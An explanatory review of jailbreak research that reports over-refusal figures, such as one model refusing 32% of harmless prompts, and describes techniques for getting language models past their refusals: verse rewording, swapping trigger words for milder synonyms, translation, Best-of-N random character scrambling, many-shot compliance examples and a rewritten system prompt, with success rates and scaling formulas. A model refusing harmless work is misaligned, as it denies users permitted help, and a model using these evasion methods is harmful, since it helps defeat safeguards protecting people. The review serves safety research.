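In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a single open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, and tried to find out why putting requests into verse works. They again used DeepSeek-R1 to turn the AILuminate prompts into poems, and the ASR rose from 10.4 to 46.9%. The rate for verse is close to the average for the 25 earlier models, but the researchers are from the same laboratory, so this isn't an independent replication. Verse was also not the only change, because the rewriting instruction called for the request to be disguised and for practical guidance in the answer, and the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose.

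They also tested 20 pairs of prose and verse prompts on the same four subjects as the hand-written poems, and labelled the responses themselves. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 6 of the prose prompts and 7 of the verse prompts. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, but the 30% rate for prose shows why the missing baseline for the 62% figure matters, since some of the hand-written poems might well have been answered as plain requests.

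For 30 of the pairs, the researchers removed one poetic feature at a time from poems that had worked and added the same feature to prose that the model had refused. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems, and adding rhyme led it to give unsafe answers to 7 of the 30 prose requests. The researchers found that milder wording, rather than the rhyme itself, was responsible for those seven answers. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced words that typically trigger a refusal with milder synonyms.

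The researchers therefore tested the vocabulary directly. Adding the prose's explicit harmful terms to the poems, and removing them from the prose, consistently changed whether the model answered, but swapping fairly neutral words did not. No single poetic device was necessary, and they concluded that the poems worked through a combination of odd style and missing trigger words. In the couplet about the scholar, this would mean that the absence of "murdered" matters more than the rhyme of "gold" and "cold".

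These are small numbers from one model, and changing one feature of a poem nearly always changes others. But the finding fits mismatched generalisation and makes that explanation more specific. If refusal is tied partly to particular words, an attacker only has to replace those words while keeping the request intelligible. This doesn't require poetry, and a synonym program can do it by accident.

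### Noticing harm and refusing

Some recent work suggests that recognising harm and refusing a request are partly separate, so a model that answers a reworded request may still have recognised the harm. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited requests for help with research misconduct and gave both versions to eight models. The largest change came from 32 edits that turned a request to do something into a question about whether doing it was acceptable, which raised refusals from 52% to 88%. The models still recognised the edited requests as misconduct in at least 94% of cases, so the difference in refusals can't come mainly from whether they noticed the misconduct.

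This test changes the request as well as its wording, because asking for a judgement is different from asking for help. But it shows that a model can identify misconduct and still help with it, which looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalisation.

Studies of models' internals also suggest that the form of a prompt affects refusal. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, known as hidden states. Earlier researchers had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, and that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) describes an experiment on one model. The researchers computed the difference between the hidden states for matched prompts in different forms, then added that difference at one layer while the model read a prompt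 it had not refused. Refusal returned in 12 of 13 cases, although the text of the prompt had not changed. The sample is small, but unlike a correlation, this result is evidence that the internal difference between two forms of a prompt can cause the difference in refusal.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the jailbreak prompts fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. Five versions gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and did not mention safety. The researchers tested these on seven open-weight models with three attacks, using temperature 0 in the main experiments. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the ASR above its level with no personality. The ASR of one attack on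 Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the model was told to be conscientious. In another combination, on Llama 3.1 8B, a change of personality lowered the ASR from 54% to 2%. Such shifts also appeared in a separate test that varied the temperature.

No personality was safer or riskier in general. The same instruction helped one attack and hindered another, even on the same model. The researchers could predict whether an attack would succeed from the position of the model's hidden states along a direction related to refusal. One reading is that many jailbreak prompts end up close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, where an irrelevant change can alter the outcome in either direction. Harmful requests without a jailbreak were evidently much further from that boundary, because their attack success rate was 0% under every personality. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the attack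 with the 56-point jump used the target model's token probabilities, which an ordinary customer often can't see.

Sorokoletova and colleagues looked for traces of the jailbreak in Qwen3-14B's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Using a summary of these weights, a simple classifier could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. It could tell unsafe answers from safe ones only about 66% of the time, when guessing would be right roughly half the time. The weights therefore clearly reflect whether the prompt is a poem, but only faintly reflect the mechanism that determines whether the model refuses or answers. That mechanism probably lies in other parts of the network, which the researchers did not examine.

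This complicates the 2023 explanation but doesn't overturn it. The gap between understanding and refusal still seems real. It can arise either because the model doesn't recognise that a request is harmful or because it recognises the harm and still doesn't refuse.

### Plain paraphrases in up to 60 languages

Poetry is an extreme kind of rewording. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) gives a better idea of what ordinary paraphrasing does to newer models. The researchers built a very large collection of variants by separating each request into a template and the words that make it harmful. In the bookshop example, "Please reveal who murdered the rich professor in this novel" might become "Please reveal who [crime] the [victim] in this novel". The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B produced each template, translated it and wrote two paraphrases of it in each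 language. It then filled the slots in each of the three versions with up to five sets of suitable words.

The researchers did this with HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours in 60 languages and 500 prompts from WildGuardMix in 44 languages. WildGuardMix's harmful prompts are often long and already contain some elaborate framing. Seven open-weight models answered all the variants at temperature 0, and another model judged the responses. The table compares the main template with its paraphrases.

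| Target model | WildGuardMix: main template | WildGuardMix: paraphrases | HarmBench: main template | HarmBench: paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 9.3% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.3% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 13.3% |
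| Apertus 70B | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

On WildGuardMix, the paraphrases had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the main template for every model, but the largest gain was 3.7 points. On HarmBench, they did slightly worse for six of the seven models. However, when individual requests were compared within each language, the paraphrases did better more often than they did worse for four models, so the HarmBench results are closer to even than the overall rates suggest. The researchers think the difference between the datasets comes from their requests. A HarmBench request is one direct sentence, so a paraphrase mostly repeats it, while paraphrasing a long WildGuardMix prompt also changes its framing.

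Translation mattered more than paraphrase for some models. Olmo refused all 200 HarmBench requests in their original English, but its average ASR over the translated variants was 13.7%, ranging from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian. Mismatched generalisation predicts this for a model whose safety training was mainly in English. Llama 3.3 is a counterexample, with an ASR of 8.0% on the English templates and an average of 5.3% in the other languages.

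GPT-OSS-20B was one of the two most resistant models, but some of its consistency across wordings comes from refusing too much. It refused 32% of the harmless prompts that the researchers made by filling the HarmBench templates with innocent words. Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5% of those prompts, but 17% of the harmless prompts based on WildGuardMix.

### Why verse had a larger effect than paraphrase

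The poems raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 35 points, and the paraphrases raised it by less than 4 at best. Better training since 2025 could explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because GPT-OSS-20B was tested in both studies. Its ASR rose from 3.9% to 23.3% when the requests were in verse, and from 0.4% to 0.5% with Neuwinger and colleagues' paraphrases of the WildGuardMix prompts.

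A likelier reason is that the two methods alter different parts of a request. DeepSeek-R1 could replace every word in a prompt, including those naming the harmful thing, as long as the poem kept the original intent. Neuwinger and colleagues removed those words before paraphrasing and inserted explicit harmful terms afterwards. Their paraphrases therefore changed the surrounding wording but kept the kind of vocabulary that Sorokoletova and colleagues found to matter most. If refusal depends heavily on that vocabulary, rewriting a prompt as verse should have a large effect and paraphrasing a template a small one. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on both sets of prompts.

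The studies also use different baselines. The poetry study compares verse with the benchmark's original prompt, while Neuwinger and colleagues compare two machine-made variants with each other, so any effect of rewriting itself cancels out. The requests and judges differ too, and the judge alone can change a result greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in less common languages had an average ASR of 96.0% with a keyword check as judge and 2.7% with a stricter language model as judge. Comparing prose with verse, or template with paraphrase, is reasonable within each study, but comparing the 43% from one with the 11% from the other is much less safe.

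For premise 2, the distribution of successes matters more than the averages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested roughly 870 translated and paraphrased variants of each HarmBench request, taking one response per variant without random sampling. For Olmo, Llama 3.3 and Apertus 70B, every request refused in its original form had at least one variant that got a harmful answer. The same was true of 87% of refused requests for Gemma, 74% for GPT-OSS-20B and 42% for Qwen3.5-27B. Because there was no random sampling, the differences in outcome come from the prompts. Sampling can explain successes when an attacker resends one prompt many times. Nguyen and colleagues got at least one harmful answer for 50% of requests by sampling 100 responses to the unchanged text.

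Qwen's successes were also concentrated in certain requests. Overall, about 1 in 300 of these variants worked. If every variant of every request had had that same chance, at least one of a request's 870 variants would have worked for about 95% of the requests, but this happened for only 42%.

Even the 42% may be too high, for two reasons. First, the variants differ in more than wording. The slots hold different words each time, and a question about another victim or another crime is strictly a new request. Within a single template, the choice of those words often decided whether the model answered. Second, small errors add up over 870 tries. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 would, by itself, produce an apparent success for about 58% of requests. The researchers had two other judge models regrade 5,000 responses, and the main results kept the same direction, but this check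 can't rule out errors that rare. Human reviewers also disagreed with the "harmful" label in 11 of 300 judgements, or 3.7%, which is about ten times Qwen's success rate. Some of Qwen's few successes may be variants that no longer asked for anything harmful.

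## What thousands of attempts achieved: the Best-of-N experiments

Neuwinger and colleagues tried about 870 variants of each request and graded the responses automatically. In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues had already tried up to 10,000 variants of each request and checked the apparent successes by hand. They needed no knowledge of language, the request or the target to make their variants, so Best-of-N is the cleanest test so far of what repetition can achieve without skill.

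### The experiment on the models of 2024

The researchers used 159 of HarmBench's standard requests. For each attempt, a program scrambled letters inside words, changed capitals at random and occasionally swapped a character for a neighbouring one in the character code. It then sent the variant to the target model at temperature 1, had GPT-4o grade the response, and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. It did not use earlier refusals to choose later variants.

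GPT-4o sometimes flagged replies that only restated the request or said very little, so the program ignored short replies and near-copies of the request, and people read the remaining flagged replies. They used a fairly generous standard, accepting any reply with information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. When they rejected a reply, the request counted as unbroken, even though the program had stopped at that reply and might have succeeded with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off.

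The table shows the attack success rate on six commercial models, all of which newer ones have since superseded.

| Target model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

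After 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o had answered 141 of the 159 requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered 124. When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. In a reply to a reader's question, Hughes and colleagues reported a 69.2% success rate after 3,000 attempts on o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

The rates for 100 and 1,000 attempts are estimates and are probably a little high. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly shuffling the order of each request's recorded attempts and averaging the results. Each record ends at its first success, so shuffling can only move that success earlier. For example, a request that first succeeded on attempt 1,000 will appear to succeed within 100 attempts in a tenth of the shuffles. The true figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts may be several points below 41%,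 though still far above 0.6%.

The researchers repeated the attack with images and audio, using up to 7,200 attempts. They put each request into a picture and varied the font, position and background, or had someone read it aloud and varied the speed, pitch and background noise. The attack success rate for images ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus, and was always lower than for text on the same model. For audio, it ranged from 59% to 87% across four models.

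These results mostly measure the models' own training. The researchers switched off the optional safety filter on Google's service, for instance, because an attacker would do the same. Repetition alone did much worse against Cygnet, a commercial system with several layers of defence, where up to 6,000 attempts succeeded on only 5% of the requests. The rate rose to 67% after the researchers guessed how one of the defences might work, which took some skill, and rewrote the system prompt to get around it.

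Skilled prompting also reduced the number of attempts needed on a less protected model. The researchers began each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of examples of a model complying with harmful requests. By itself, this known technique succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests. Combined with random changes, it needed 218 attempts to reach the success rate that Best-of-N alone had reached after 6,000.

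### What the random changes added

Comparing one unchanged request with 10,000 changed ones doesn't separate the effect of the changes from the effect of trying 10,000 times. As a control, Hughes and colleagues therefore sent each unchanged request 500 times at temperature 1. With 500 changed versions, the ASR was about 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% on GPT-4o. This was 3.5 times the rate for the unchanged requests on two of the models and 22 times on the third. The third was probably Claude, although the paper's text appears to swap the results for Claude and GPT-4o. If it was Claude, repetition alone succeeded for roughly 7% of the requests on Gemini, 3% on Claude and 19% on GPT-4o.

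Results from other experiments differ on how often resampling succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues reached a 50% success rate on Llama 2 7B by sampling 100 responses to each unchanged request. With one response per request, the model had given no harmful answers. The success rate was 100% when measured by a keyword check, but some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports much smaller gains for the better-defended models. Repeating unchanged requests up to a query limit raised the ASR from 4.6% to 7% on GPT-4o and from 3.2% to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. On Vicuna, an open-weight model with little safety training, the ASR rose from 32% to 83%. Llama 2 reached only 7%, so Nguyen and colleagues' 50% may be due in large part to their judge or sampling settings. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026)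 also found diminishing returns from resampling, with much of the increase coming between small and moderate numbers of responses.

In a second control, Hughes and colleagues kept the random changes to the prompt but set the temperature to 0. After 10,000 attempts, the ASR was 0.7 points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Resending unchanged requests at temperature 0 produced almost no jailbreaks on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Changing the prompt can therefore produce jailbreaks without random sampling, but combining the two works considerably better on some models.

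The researchers also looked for patterns in the changes that worked. For text, they gave the target models lists of successful and unsuccessful variants and asked them to describe each list, but the descriptions revealed no difference. This test is rather weak, because a language model may be unable to describe a pattern that affects its behaviour. For audio, they compared the settings of the successful changes with the content of the requests and found no significant relationship.

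### Is variance the explanation?

Hughes and colleagues infer, partly by elimination, that Best-of-N likely works by adding variance to the input and that no particular change is responsible. The changes show no visible pattern. The target model's randomness can't be the whole explanation, because resampling the same prompt does much worse and the attack still works at temperature 0. The attack also doesn't seem to find reliable jailbreaks, since a successful prompt worked again less than a third of the time at temperature 1.

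But models might be more likely to answer a request when its text is garbled, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Each variant would then have a somewhat better chance of succeeding than the original prompt, and the variety among them would add little to the success rate.

The main experiment can't distinguish these explanations. *Escaping Alignment* points out that with one response per variant, the chance of success within N attempts depends only on the request's average success probability across variants, not on how that probability differs between them.

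Variance can still help by raising the average chance of an answer. Suppose, as in the first section, that a reply's opening comes down to a refusal token and an answer token, and that the refusal token scores 9 points higher for the unchanged request. At temperature 1, the model answers about once in 8,100 tries. Now suppose random changes increase the gap to 12 points for half of the variants and reduce it to 6 for the other half. The average gap is still 9, but the average chance of an answer rises to about 1 in 800, because the easier variants gain far more than the harder ones lose. Variance could therefore explain the results, but so could changes that reduced the gap to 6.7 points for every variant, which would also give a chance of about 1 in 800. A Best-of-N run would look the same in both cases.

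To tell them apart, researchers need several responses to each variant. *Escaping Alignment* sampled up to 300 responses to each of 100 variants per request, using small open-weight models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of success depended heavily on the variant, while on Gemma 2 9B it was much more similar across variants of the same request. How much the variant matters therefore seems to depend on the model.

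Successful variants may also have more in common than Hughes and colleagues could see. *Escaping Alignment* used a simple statistical model to predict a variant's success rate from the target model's hidden states after it had processed the variant but before it began to reply. On variants held back from the fitting, the statistical model accounted for 69% of the differences in success rate between variants of the same request. This pattern was in the target model's hidden states and not necessarily visible in the text. Most of these variants were made by adding noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, which requires access to the model's internals. A check with character changes gave broadly similar results.

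Even if no individual misspelling is special, some kinds of random change work better than others. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on requests from SORRY-Bench, using 25 random variants per request and no random sampling in the models' responses. Editing, inserting or deleting characters throughout the request raised the success rate by at least 10 points on nearly all of the models. Adding a block of random characters in one place helped less, in some cases less than half as much. The researchers suggest this is because scattered changes alter more of the tokens the model reads.

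Vega and colleagues also found that adding random changes on top of temperature sampling generally lowered the success rate, although deleting characters still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. The experiments measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Hughes and colleagues' first control. To limit the effect of the judge's errors, Vega and colleagues counted a request as broken only if a minimum share of the 25 responses complied. This measure can miss the rare successes that Best-of-N relies on. Most of their models were also small, and several had no explicit safety training, so the changes may have had less room to improve on resampling alone.

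Random character changes raise the average chance of an answer on many models, and an attacker doesn't need to know in advance which change will work. Variation between prompts probably explains part of Best-of-N's success, but how much it explains differs from model to model.

### The same requests are hard for most models

Hughes and colleagues measured a request's difficulty by the number of attempts it took to break. For each target model, they ranked the requests from easiest to hardest, with all unbroken requests tied for last. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Most pairs of models had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8.

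When the researchers repeated the attack on GPT-4o mini with different random changes, the rankings from those runs had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86. Rankings from different companies' models were therefore nearly as similar as rankings from separate runs on one model. The number of attempts was much less consistent, and for a single request it often varied by a factor of 100 or more between models and runs.

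Part of the agreement may come from the grading. GPT-4o judged every target's responses, so a request it tended to grade leniently would look easy on every target. But this probably doesn't explain most of the correlation, since people reviewed the successes.

One of the models was a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. Best-of-N still succeeded on 52% of the requests, compared with 94% for the ordinary Llama model. The ranking of requests by difficulty for the circuit-breaking model correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the rankings for the other models, which suggests that it protects against somewhat different requests.

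Because of these correlations, an attacker gains less by switching targets than if models failed independently. A request that fails thousands of times on one conventionally trained model will probably be hard on another, though a model with a different kind of defence may offer a better chance. The correlations also mean that the choice of test requests can raise or lower the measured success rate for nearly every model at once.

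### Tests on newer models

Providers have had time to respond to the attack. Hughes and colleagues told other leading AI companies about it before publishing, and they released their code. The version of the paper for NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, adds that the attack works on reasoning models like o1. But as of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment on the current leading commercial models.

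The closest replications used small open-weight models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the original code, with up to 7,200 attempts, succeeded on 98% of the requests against Llama 2 7B and 82% against Gemma 2 2B. A new form of safety training lowered these rates to 14% and 12%. Other researchers have therefore reproduced the attack, and a model's training can greatly change the success rate.

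*Escaping Alignment* reports runs of 10,000 variants per request on two Qwen2.5 models. Under the stricter judging methods, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a jailbreak. The study left out leading commercial models because of the computing cost and because attacking them would violate the providers' terms of service. These obstacles may help explain why nobody has published a repeat of the experiment on newer systems.

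*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested much newer models. It applied six fixed disguises, such as ciphers, to each of 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%), and its Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%). When an attacker model could instead revise its prompts after seeing the target's responses, it succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, though it could query the target many times per request.

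The low success rates for fixed disguises suggest that simple obfuscation rarely works on these two models. They don't show how well 10,000 random variants would work, because each request got only six tries and the disguises were not random character changes. An average success rate per attempt also isn't enough to predict this, because successes can be concentrated in a few requests, as they were for Qwen3.5-27B.

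## How success grows with the number of attempts

Researchers forecast the results of thousands of attempts by estimating the chance of success on a single request and then how that chance varies across a set of requests.

### One request and a mixed set

Suppose every attempt at a request has the same probability p of getting a harmful answer. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and N in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

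1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.001, this gives a 10% chance of success after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. For any small p, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance of success and about 3/p give 95%. A request with a tenth of the success probability needs ten times as many attempts.

Real test sets contain both easy and hard requests. Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0.0001. ASR@N is then the average of the two halves' curves.

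| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | Whole set | Uniform set with the same average p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

With one attempt per request, the results for the mixed and uniform sets are indistinguishable. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker has broken nearly every request in the uniform set but only 55% of those in the mixed set. In the mixed set, the attacker breaks the easy requests early and spends most later attempts on the hard ones.

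Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, report a case in which the average success rate is misleading. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on Gemma 2 9B, protected by one of two defences. The first defence stopped 99.8% of attempts, but 12 requests still got a harmful answer at least once. The second stopped only 95.6%, letting through about 22 times as many attempts, but these were concentrated in just 10 requests.

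### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their Best-of-N results roughly followed a simple formula,

−log(ASR) ≈ aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants that differ between target models. When the ASR is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, the share of requests that remain unbroken. A relationship of this kind is called a power law, and it means that each tenfold increase in N multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor.

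The jailbreak success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 78% after 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.89, 0.46 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halved the value. Extending the trend from the first two rates gives a forecast of 79% for the third.

The researchers tested such forecasts by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the ASR after 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. Forecasts for 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

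*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the good fit is surprising, because the chance that every attempt at a single request fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. For a request with p = 0.001, that chance is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. In the experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every attempt had failed for 37% of the requests after 1,000 attempts, but this was still true of 22% after 10,000.

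The hardest requests explain the shape of the overall curve. After N attempts, an attacker has broken nearly all the requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/N, and hardly any whose p is well below it. The share still unbroken is therefore close to the share with p below 1/N. Suppose that half of the requests with p below 0.01 also have p below 0.001, and half of those have p below 0.0001. Each tenfold increase in attempts then about halves the number of unbroken requests, even though the chance that any individual request stays unbroken falls exponentially.

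Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the power law with exponent b appears if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild assumptions, only if it is. The set must therefore have a heavy tail of very hard requests, and b depends on how quickly that tail thins out.

They checked this explanation on Hughes and colleagues' data and on small language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. In both cases the individual curves were exponential, and most of the models had the required tail. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose ASR had risen faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack broke every request on that model within the attempts allowed, leaving no tail. (Hughes and colleagues' own figure for Llama is 94%, perhaps because people later rejected some of the successes.)

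The exponent therefore depends on the attack, target model, judge and test set. For example, removing the hardest requests from HarmBench would make the same attack on the same model appear to improve faster with more attempts.

### Forecasts from 100 attempts

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms is simple but uses the data poorly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes inaccurate forecasts to statistical flaws in this method. It recommends modelling the spread of success probabilities directly and devoting more of the attempts to the hardest problems.

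Feng and colleagues developed a method of this kind for jailbreaks in January 2026, called SABER. They assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

The average of p is α/(α + β), while α alone determines how thickly requests cluster near zero. To estimate both numbers, the researchers make n attempts at each request and find the α and β that best explain the counts of successes. For large N, the share of unbroken requests is then a constant multiplied by N^(−α), which is the same power law with b = α. The unknown constant cancels out if they divide the formula for N attempts by the formula for n, which gives

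ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

For example, suppose an attack breaks 75% of requests within 100 attempts and α = 0.37. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.25 × 0.1^0.37, or about 89%. For 10,000 it is about 95%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues had used. They combined three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges, and collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. SABER forecast ASR@1000 from only 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler forecast.

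The simpler method takes each request's observed success rate as its true p. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0, so the method forecasts that it will never succeed. But if p is really 0.001, the request has a 90% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000. The simpler method therefore tends to underestimate success, most of all when many requests are hard but not impossible.

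SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given ASR. In one case it forecast 466 attempts for an ASR of 95%, and the true number was 484. In two other cases it forecast 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 320 and 223. These tests used 200 attempts per request, so the forecasts did not extrapolate far beyond the data.

The ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues compared random character changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that an attacker adds to the end of a request. The fitted values under one of the judges give single-attempt success rates of about 15% for the character changes and 27% for ADV-LLM. By 15 attempts the character changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

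This is because α was 0.37 for the character changes and only 0.16 for ADV-LLM. To halve the number of unbroken requests, an attacker needs about 6.5 times as many attempts with the character changes and about 76 times as many with ADV-LLM. The paper contains a remark that a small α means risk grows rapidly, but its formula implies the reverse. A tester who made only one attempt per request would have picked the wrong attack as the greater threat to this model.

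The Beta distribution passed the researchers' statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests had success rates close to 0 or 1. The forecasts for these three were still fairly accurate, but the researchers tested forecasts only up to 1,000 attempts, and the errors were mostly underestimates.

### Where the curve may bend

*Escaping Alignment* argues that the underestimates occur because the exponent isn't constant. Its model assumes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. In the tail of that curve, very hard requests become scarce at an increasing rate, so each tenfold increase in attempts breaks a larger share of the remaining requests than the last.

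To test this, the study fitted its model to 100 variants per request on two Qwen2.5 models and forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variants. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta model. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. The low starting value is uninformative because any such curve starts out nearly flat. Under a true power law, however, the exponent would then have settled at a constant value, and it instead kept rising, including with a stricter judge.

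This result fits the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues got for the most vulnerable models they tested. But it comes from two small models, and mostly from variants made by adding noise inside the models, so the exact shape of the curve for commercial models is still unknown.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a sharper bend. They sampled repeated responses to harmful requests with and without an added string of text that a program had optimised to weaken refusal. Without the string, the share of unbroken requests followed a power law. With it, the share on some models eventually fell exponentially:

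1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

The researchers call this a polynomial–exponential crossover. It assumes that even the hardest request has some minimum success probability, in which case μ is roughly equal to that minimum. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is 0 and only the power law remains. With a minimum of 0.01, the exponential term multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 0.9 after 10 attempts, by 0.37 after 100 and by 0.00004 after 1,000. The curve looks like a power law at first and drops steeply once N is well past 1/μ.

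Halder and colleagues saw the bend on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, but the success rate on a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law even with an added string. They conclude that the outcome depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training. Every request has a real chance of success under a strong attack, but some almost never succeed when the attack is weak.

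The same bend can also appear simply because the test set is finite. One request must be the hardest, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the average follows that request's exponential curve. *Escaping Alignment* tested this by drawing random subsets of its 400 requests, and found that the bend came later in larger subsets. This suggests that the size of the test set caused the bend in the paper's own data. The paper didn't test Halder and colleagues' optimised strings, so their explanation may still be right for those.

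An unreliable judge could also produce a bend, because random false alarms give every request a minimum measured p, even if the model never answers it.

### Rare answers at the scale of deployment

So far N has been the number of attempts at one request. A company that runs a model has a related problem, because it receives millions of different prompts and most get a single response. If prompt i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one among n prompts is

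1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each prompt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a jailbreak, a million prompts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. A test of 1,000 such prompts would almost certainly find none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict these failures from a small test. They measured each prompt's p, even when it was tiny, rather than recording only whether the prompt worked. They then looked at how the largest values of p grew with the number of prompts. They found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, where Q(n) is the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds.

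For example, suppose the top one in 100 prompts has p = 0.0001 and the top one in 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −log Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about p = 0.006 for the top one in 10,000 and 0.02 for the top one in 100,000. The method fits its line to the ten highest values in the test set because these account for most of the risk.

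The researchers had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Their method was still better than a simpler one that extrapolated from typical prompts. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

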